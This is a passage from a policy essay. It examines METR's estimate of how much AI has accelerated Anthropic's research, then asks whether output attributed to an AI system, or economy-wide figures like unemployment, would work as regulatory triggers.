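METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but said this was substantially uncertain. Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR also thought factors other than AI had probably played a part in late 2025, which gives some support to Anthropic's explanation for the early gains.

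Progress at 1.9 times the old pace is an increase of 0.9. If AI caused 80% of that increase, the AI-attributable pace is

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

The same calculation for METR's other estimates gives the following results.

| METR's estimate | Overall pace | Pace if AI caused 80% of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest from other methods | 1.1 | 1.08 |
| With all developers' models | 1.4 | 1.32 |
| Bottom of the confidence interval | 1.5 | 1.40 |
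| Central estimate | 1.9 | 1.72 |
| Top of the confidence interval | 2.8 | 2.44 |
| Highest from other methods | 2.9 | 2.52 |

The central estimate is 1.9 times the old pace, and the top of the interval is well above 2. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, the overall pace would have to reach 2.25 times the old one for AI alone to account for a doubling. At the central estimate, AI can't have doubled the pace even if it caused all of the acceleration, so better evidence about its share wouldn't change the answer.

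The calculation is also less exact than it looks. The 1.9 is an average over a year, while the 80% is a guess about the acceleration now. If AI's share grew during that year, multiplying the two applies the current share to earlier months when it was lower. The result also changes slightly if AI and the other factors multiply each other's effects. AI's part is then 80% of the logarithm of the acceleration, which gives 1.9^0.8, or about 1.67.

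A single share also assumes that the contributions of AI and everything else add up to the total. They don't if new researchers are useful mainly because they have AI tools. The law firm's AI service and its reorganization depended on each other in the same way. METR's reasons for the 80% might address this, but Cotra says Anthropic redacted them.

### Was the threshold already crossed?

In its August risk report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic was less certain in the private version that METR read. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible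 we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR used figures in the private report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of Anthropic's leading indicators. According to Brinsa, METR thought "roughly two" would have been a more informative description than "less than two". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any of these estimates, but it allowed Anthropic to tell the public that it was below the threshold.

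In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what it calls the early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger is high.

In early November, Anthropic told potential investors in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, Cotra reports. A few days later, it released Claude Mythos 5.2 and decided that the model did not cross the threshold either.

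Mowshowitz (2026) discusses that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2". Autonomy Threat Model 2 is Anthropic's name for the risks from automated research. Mowshowitz objects that METR had estimated an acceleration of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3, only days before. He accepts Anthropic's decisions on biological weapons and on the risk of misaligned models, but he considers all such decisions "a function of vibes" in the end, because Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides whether it amounts to a new threshold.

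Cotra also thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold, based on METR's report and the July wording. Under that wording, METR's 80% doesn't reduce the 1.9, because AI only has to be a plausible cause of the overall doubling. Anthropic can reply that 1.9 is less than 2. METR's baseline is also an average from March 2024 to October 2025, and the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much may have been higher.

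Anthropic's own test also covers a doubling that it expects, which weakens this defense. A company that tells investors it may imminently meet the threshold is close to saying that it expects a doubling. The evidence doesn't prove that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by November, but a confident "no" is hard to justify.

METR's technical evaluation of Mythos 5.2 doesn't settle the dispute about doubling the pace because, as with Mythos 5, the finding is about replacing researchers. In observations dated September 23, METR (2026) called the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. METR wrote this before finishing its assessment of Anthropic, and refers readers to that assessment for its broader view.

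### Easier than an economy in some ways, harder in others

Anthropic's problem is simpler than measuring what an AI system adds to a national economy. METR could interview the people doing the work and look up how much computing power and how many staff the company had, which a statistician can't do for millions of firms. METR also didn't have to divide the credit among competing AI systems, because the July test counts AI's contribution as a whole. And it didn't need to know how clients, suppliers and rivals shared the gains, because the threshold doesn't depend on income.

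A rough estimate can be enough to show whether the acceleration is above or below the threshold of 2. If METR had found an acceleration of 1.1 under every method, or of 5, nobody would have needed to know whether AI's share was 70% or 90%. Precision mattered because the estimates were so close to 2.

In other respects, research progress is harder to measure than output. Cases and dollars are fixed units, but a point on a benchmark index might not represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. If a point near the top represented half as much improvement as one lower down, 29 points a year would be no faster than the old rate of 15. The index also consists largely of tasks with clear answers, so it may not measure the judgment researchers need to choose which problem to work on.

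Anthropic also has no comparison group. When Italy blocked ChatGPT, economists could compare Italian programmers with French ones, but no other company does the same research as Anthropic without AI. Anthropic could withhold AI from some of its researchers for a few months, but it would then face the problems METR had in its programmer trials, and the researchers without AI would still benefit from their colleagues' faster work. Comparing today's research with research from before AI also gets harder each year because both the models and the projects change.

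Secrecy is another difficulty. A tax office can demand a company's accounts without revealing them to competitors, but the evidence for faster AI research includes the methods that made it faster, so publishing it could speed up competitors' research. A British House of Commons committee asked about the redactions in November. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish operations, replied on December 4 that the company broadly agrees with METR's conclusions but cannot give the committee the full report. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

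## Would a threshold on attributed output work as a regulatory trigger?

A threshold on the output attributed to one AI system would be a poor trigger for safety rules, and only a slightly better one for sharing gains. Anthropic struggled to decide whether AI had doubled the pace of the company's research, even though it could study its own staff, computers and records. A regulator would have to make the same kind of judgment about a whole economy. Attributed output could still help a regulator choose which systems to examine. Other triggers avoid attribution by using economy-wide figures, such as the unemployment rate.

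### Five tests for a trigger

Bommasani and colleagues suggest that once policymakers have a quantity that fits a rule's purpose, they check when it can first be measured, whether people agree on how to measure it, and whether outsiders can verify it. A rule that costs companies money also has to withstand court challenges and attempts to manipulate the figure.

| Test | Limiting danger | Sharing gains or losses |
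|---|---|---|
| Link to the harm or benefit | weak for misuse, better for dependence | fairly close for gains, weak for lost jobs |
| Available in time | no | yes, if a year's delay is acceptable |
| Competent measurers agree | no | no, and the rule needs more precision |
| Hard to manipulate | no | no |
| Defensible in court | only if the law fixes the method | only if the law fixes the method |

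A threshold on attributed output would trigger regulation late, which is especially a problem for safety rules. Nobody can measure a system's effect on the economy until customers have used it for a while. Bommasani and colleagues point out that this delay limits what a rule can require. If a system crosses the threshold two years after release, the regulator can still demand incident reports and backup plans, but it is too late to demand pre-release tests or more careful choice of training data.

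Outsiders also need a way to check the figure. Bommasani and colleagues cite New York as a warning. Companies there judged for themselves whether a rule on AI applied to them, and the result was widespread "null compliance", in which companies publish nothing and outsiders can't tell whether they are exempt or breaking the law. To check an output figure, a regulator would need both the developer's usage logs and its customers' sales records.

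When an American court reviews an agency's decision, it generally asks whether the agency reasonably explained how the evidence led to that decision. An agency that had picked one of several conflicting estimates would have difficulty explaining its choice. If the legislature wrote the method into the law, the agency would only have to show that it had followed the method, but the figure would be no more accurate.

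Output is a more relevant measure for sharing gains, but it can be badly misleading about losses. Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework (2026) notes that companies can use AI to produce the same output with fewer people or more with the same number. Suppose two law firms each have 150 lawyers, every lawyer finishes one case a month, and an AI system raises this to 1.5.

| | Before | Firm A keeps its staff | Firm B keeps its output |
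|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 150 | 150 | 100 |
| Cases a month | 150 | 225 | 150 |
| Extra cases | | 75 | 0 |
| Jobs lost | | 0 | 50 |

If extra output triggered aid for displaced workers, the aid would start because of Firm A, where nobody lost a job. Firm B would add no extra output unless its 50 former lawyers found work elsewhere.

Output also differs from the money available to share. *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (Nayebi, 2025) uses a model to estimate that AI would have to be about five to six times as productive as existing automation for its profits to fund a basic income costing 11% of GDP. The requirement rises when AI companies compete harder, because competition cuts their profits. Two countries with the same AI output could therefore have very different amounts to distribute.

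### A $50 billion threshold

Suppose a law applies to any AI system that adds at least $50 billion a year to American output. GDP was running at $33.06 trillion a year in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026). In Acemoglu's forecast, AI adds 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and in Aghion and Bunel's it adds 0.68. If labor and capital stay the same, output rises by the same percentage. The system handles 30% of the country's AI use, and the regulator assigns it the same share of the gain:

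attributed output = GDP × yearly gain from AI × system's share of AI use

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain from all AI | $23 billion | $225 billion |
| 30% of the gain | $7 billion | $67 billion |
| Does the $50 billion law apply? | no | yes |
| Share of AI use needed to reach $50 billion | 216% (impossible) | 22% |

The system and its customers are the same in both columns. Both forecasts come from well-known economists who used the same formula, so if the regulator chose one, the company or its critics could cite the other.

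With the lower forecast, no system could reach the threshold, because all AI use together adds only $23 billion. With the higher one, any system with more than about 22% of AI use would reach it. Once the regulator has chosen a forecast and looked up GDP, systems differ only in their share of AI use. The law could just as well set its threshold at about 22% of AI use, a measure of volume, and skip the attribution.

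The law would also have to specify whether it counts one year's addition or everything the system has added so far. At $7 billion a year, the running total would pass $50 billion in the eighth year. The law would need a baseline too, meaning the output expected without the system. If rival systems could have produced 90% of the $67 billion, this system adds only $6.7 billion, about the same as under the lower forecast.

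Waiting for better GDP figures wouldn't settle the matter. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts growth at an annual rate of 4.3%, up from 3.4% in the first estimate. The revision raised estimated output for the quarter by about 0.2%, or roughly $70 billion at an annual rate, which is more than either result in the table.

### Dangers that output would miss

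A developer can use a system internally for months before selling it. If the law counts only what customers produce with the system, its attributed output during that time is zero. Brundage and colleagues note that a model can cause harm even if its developer never puts it into an external product, and they recommend that audits cover internal use. The feedback loop that worries Anthropic would also begin during internal use. Counting internal work wouldn't help much, because it has no market price. Statisticians would value it at cost, so a system that cheaply discovered how to disable a power grid would add almost nothing to the measured output.

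Small companies can build risky models. Bommasani and colleagues give the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example and warn that thresholds based on a company's size may overlook such developers. A threshold on output would have the same problem, because it measures commercial success. Someone planning an attack might need only a few hundred answers from a model, costing a few dollars.

The value of an AI system's output can fall as its use grows. Suppose a system reviews 10 million contracts in one year at $100 each, and 30 million the next year at $20 each. The reviews are worth $1 billion in the first year and $600 million in the second. A law with an $800 million threshold would stop applying in the second year, even though three times as much work then depends on the system. Valuing the second year's reviews at the old price would keep the system above the threshold, but it would overstate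 their worth, as 2023 prices did for AI services.

### How a company could stay below the threshold

The company with $67 billion of attributed output could split its system into two products, one for law firms and one for everyone else. If use were split evenly, each product would have about $34 billion of attributed output, and the law would apply to neither. A regulator could respond by adding up the output of all products built on the same model. The company might then train a separate model for each product, which would be expensive but possibly cheaper than complying.

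The company could also send some of the work to a smaller model. Many requests are simple enough for one, and the switch saves money anyway, so a regulator would struggle to prove that the company did it to avoid the law. Moving 8 of the system's 30 percentage points of AI use would be enough to get under the threshold, because the attributed output for a 22% share is $49.5 billion.

The easiest way for a company to lower its attributed output is to argue for a favorable baseline, by claiming that customers would otherwise have used an excellent rival. If its sales staff have told customers that no rival comes close, the regulator could use those claims as evidence, but sales claims are not a reliable measure of output either.

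Companies respond even to thresholds based on things that are much easier to check than attributed output, such as the number of employees, which an inspector can count. In France, many labor rules start at 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) reports an unusually large number of French companies just below that size.

Some ways of avoiding the threshold would be welcome. If the law measured what customers would lose without the system, a company could lower its figure by making it easier to switch to a rival, which a regulator worried about dependence would want.

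### The case for using output

The best argument for an output threshold is that heavy economic reliance is itself a risk. If thousands of hospitals, banks and courts use the same AI system, one fault or sudden withdrawal could disrupt them all at once, even if the system has no dangerous capabilities. Bommasani and colleagues point to a precedent in American law, which subjects banks with at least $250 billion in assets to closer supervision. They think measures of a model's impact suit rules meant to increase scrutiny of systems likely to cause large-scale disruption.

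Bommasani and colleagues add that the type of use matters, especially in areas such as hiring, housing, health and criminal justice, where a decision can change someone's life. A count of business users gives equal weight to a florist and a hospital. An output figure would give more weight to whichever did more with the system, but it would measure this in money, so a hedge fund might count for more than an emergency room.

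Compute is also a poor measure of danger. Models that produce text, images or video need very different amounts of compute, and better training methods let developers get the same abilities from less. Training compute doesn't show how many people will use the finished model either. Supporters of an output threshold can fairly ask why lawmakers who accept such a rough proxy should reject output for being rough.

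But engineers who examine the same training run will get roughly the same figure for compute, while economists who examine the same AI system may get output figures that differ by a factor of ten. Either group may still disagree about how much danger its figure implies. The argument about reliance is stronger, but it supports measuring reliance directly. A regulator could do that without attributing output to the system, by asking hospitals and banks how long they could operate without it and asking rival suppliers how much spare capacity they have.

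### Acting on an uncertain figure

How sure a regulator needs to be depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let p be the probability that a system is above the threshold. Let C be the cost of applying the rule to a system that is below it, and L the loss from not applying it to one that is above. Applying the rule is the better choice when

p × L > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as

p > C / (C + L)

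Suppose L is $200 million. If the rule requires a report that costs $2 million, the regulator should apply it when there is at least a 1% chance that the system is above the threshold. If the rule suspends sales at a cost of $1 billion, the regulator should apply it only when that chance is at least 83%.

A law could build in this caution by comparing its threshold with the upper end of a range of estimates. METR's confidence interval for the pace of Anthropic's research was 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier pace, so it would have crossed a threshold of 2 without any argument over the central estimate of 1.9. A company that disliked the result could narrow the range by sharing better data.

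The upper end of the range for output may be so high that the threshold covers almost everyone. Anthropic's highest estimate from Claude conversations was about 5 percentage points of labor productivity growth a year. If hours worked stayed the same, that would be worth about $1.65 trillion, and a system with 3.1% of AI use would cross the $50 billion threshold. Lawmakers would have to decide which methods count toward the range, and companies would lobby them over that choice.

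Another option is a presumption that the company can rebut, as in the Digital Markets Act. The law would cover any system with more than a certain number of business users, unless the company proved that the system's contribution was small. This puts the burden of proof on the company, which has the usage records. But neither side can prove much about attributed output, so the company would usually lose. In practice the user count would become the rule, which is fine if it is a sensible threshold by itself. The company's duties would also have to apply during the dispute, since a patent case about the value of one feature can last more than five years.

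Regulators could also combine several indicators in a scorecard, as bank supervisors do. Averaging works reasonably well for banks because every indicator concerns the same danger, the damage a bank's failure would cause. AI systems can be dangerous for unrelated reasons, and an average can hide one of them. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 100.

| | Unreleased model | Popular writing assistant |
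|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 95 | 20 |
| Number of users | 0 | 95 |
| Difficulty of replacing it | 5 | 50 |
| **Average** | **33** | **55** |

A threshold of 50 on the average score would cover the writing assistant but miss the model that is good at dangerous tasks. The law would cover both if a score above 90 in any one row were enough. Attributed output could be another row, where an error would do less harm than in a rule based on output alone.

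The safest use of an output figure is to prompt closer examination. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) distinguishes limits on what developers may do with their systems from procedural requirements such as registration, documentation and incident reports. The paper accepts that thin evidence can justify delaying the limits, but treats it as a reason to introduce the requirements sooner, because they produce the missing evidence. If an output threshold triggers only these requirements, a company covered by mistake because output is a poor proxy just has some unnecessary paperwork to do.

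Casper and colleagues make this argument about thresholds on compute and cost, but it applies equally well to output. Developers may reply that registration tends to lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues respond that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers, which is how a democracy should work. This is a good answer to a large developer, but it is less reassuring to a small one without a legal department.

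Under this approach, a regulator who learned that a system might add anything from $7 billion to $67 billion could ask who depends on it and what they would do if they lost it, without deciding which figure was right. The output figure should only add systems to the regulator's list, because a law that required both high compute and high output would miss a dangerous model still in internal use. Regulators also need a way to add systems that every fixed threshold misses. Bommasani and colleagues note that in the EU, a scientific panel can alert regulators to such models.

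### Triggers that don't single out one system

Some triggers use figures for the whole economy, such as the unemployment rate. These suit rules about sharing gains and losses, but they can't protect against a cyberattack, which can happen while unemployment is low.

In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed that the American government automatically send people money at the start of a recession, without waiting for Congress. Her trigger, now called the Sahm rule, is met when the three-month average unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest three-month average in the previous year. The government publishes the unemployment rate every month and rarely revises it by much. Anyone can check the calculation, and a company can't change the result by splitting a product in two.

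The rule can still give a false alarm. In the summer of 2024 the rise passed 0.5 points but no recession followed, partly because unemployment had gone up as more people started looking for work. The rule could also miss a slow change. If AI raised unemployment by a steady 0.04 points a month, the rise over a year would be only 0.48 points, so the trigger would never take effect, even though unemployment would be 2.4 points higher after five years.

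Anthropic would avoid this problem by using the level of unemployment as the main trigger. Its framework has three tiers:

| Unemployment | Examples of Anthropic's proposals |
|---|---|
| about 5%, with many people changing jobs | investment accounts for all Americans, training grants, insurance against lower pay in a new job |
| about 10% | longer unemployment benefits, support for the worst-hit industries |
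| above historical peaks | long-term income support, with new taxes as a subject for research |

At about 10% unemployment, Anthropic would also support government rules and incentives to manage how fast companies displace workers, provided they apply to all companies. Unemployment could then trigger regulation without anyone working out which AI system was responsible. The top tier doesn't have a number yet. The official monthly rate reached nearly 15% in April 2020, while estimates for the Great Depression are around 25%, so lawmakers would have to decide which peak to use.

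Automatic triggers don't always work well. A 1970 program extends unemployment benefits when a state's unemployment rate is high, but Anthropic says the program's triggers "can fire late and unevenly", and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions.

Unemployment figures also leave out people who have stopped looking for work. Suppose 95 of 100 people have jobs and 5 are looking for one, so unemployment is 5%. If 5 workers lose their jobs and give up looking, only 90 people are working, but unemployment rises just to 5.3%, or 5 out of 95. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay from May 2026, cites a survey in which economists forecast unemployment of only 6% in 2030 and 2050 even if AI advanced rapidly. They expected a larger drop in the share of people working or looking for work. If they are right, Anthropic's 10% tier would not take effect. Anthropic also recommends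 watching other signals, including labor force participation, wages and labor's share of income.

Labor's share is the part of national income that people receive for their work. AI could lower it even if most people kept their jobs, for instance if their pay stagnated while profits rose. But it can fall for many other reasons. EconoTimes reports that corporate earnings rose from $3.59 trillion to $4.42 trillion in the year to the third quarter of 2026, or from 11.5% to 13.4% of GDP. The economist Mark Zandi attributed companies' larger share to factors such as weaker unions, dominant companies, tariffs and lower corporate taxes. Measuring labor's share also involves a small attribution problem. Statisticians have to estimate how much of a law partner's income, for example, is pay for legal work and how much is a return on owning the firm.

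*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* also calls for "self-activating triggers". AI companies would commit now to share profits and compensate people for lost jobs if unemployment reached an agreed level. This would avoid costly decisions today based on predictions that may be wrong. The essay predicts a serious political backlash if unemployment rises by 2 percentage points and people blame AI, but it calls that figure arbitrary and says nobody can yet attribute a rise in unemployment to AI precisely.

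A contract could avoid that difficulty by basing payment on the unemployment rate, whatever the cause. An AI company might promise a tenth of its profit in any year when unemployment averaged more than 8%, even if an oil crisis caused it. The company would owe nothing if the same crisis had wiped out its profit.

Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), a collection of ideas that the company doesn't necessarily endorse, describes a program by Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning for workers displaced by AI. It could start at about $700 million a year and grow or shrink with the pace of displacement. Officials wouldn't have to attribute job losses to particular AI systems, but they would still have to estimate how many people would have kept their jobs without AI. The same collection includes a tax on tokens sold to end users, which is much easier to administer because developers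 already count tokens for billing. The tax would be the same whether a token appeared in a joke or a contract, so it wouldn't measure what the use of AI was worth.
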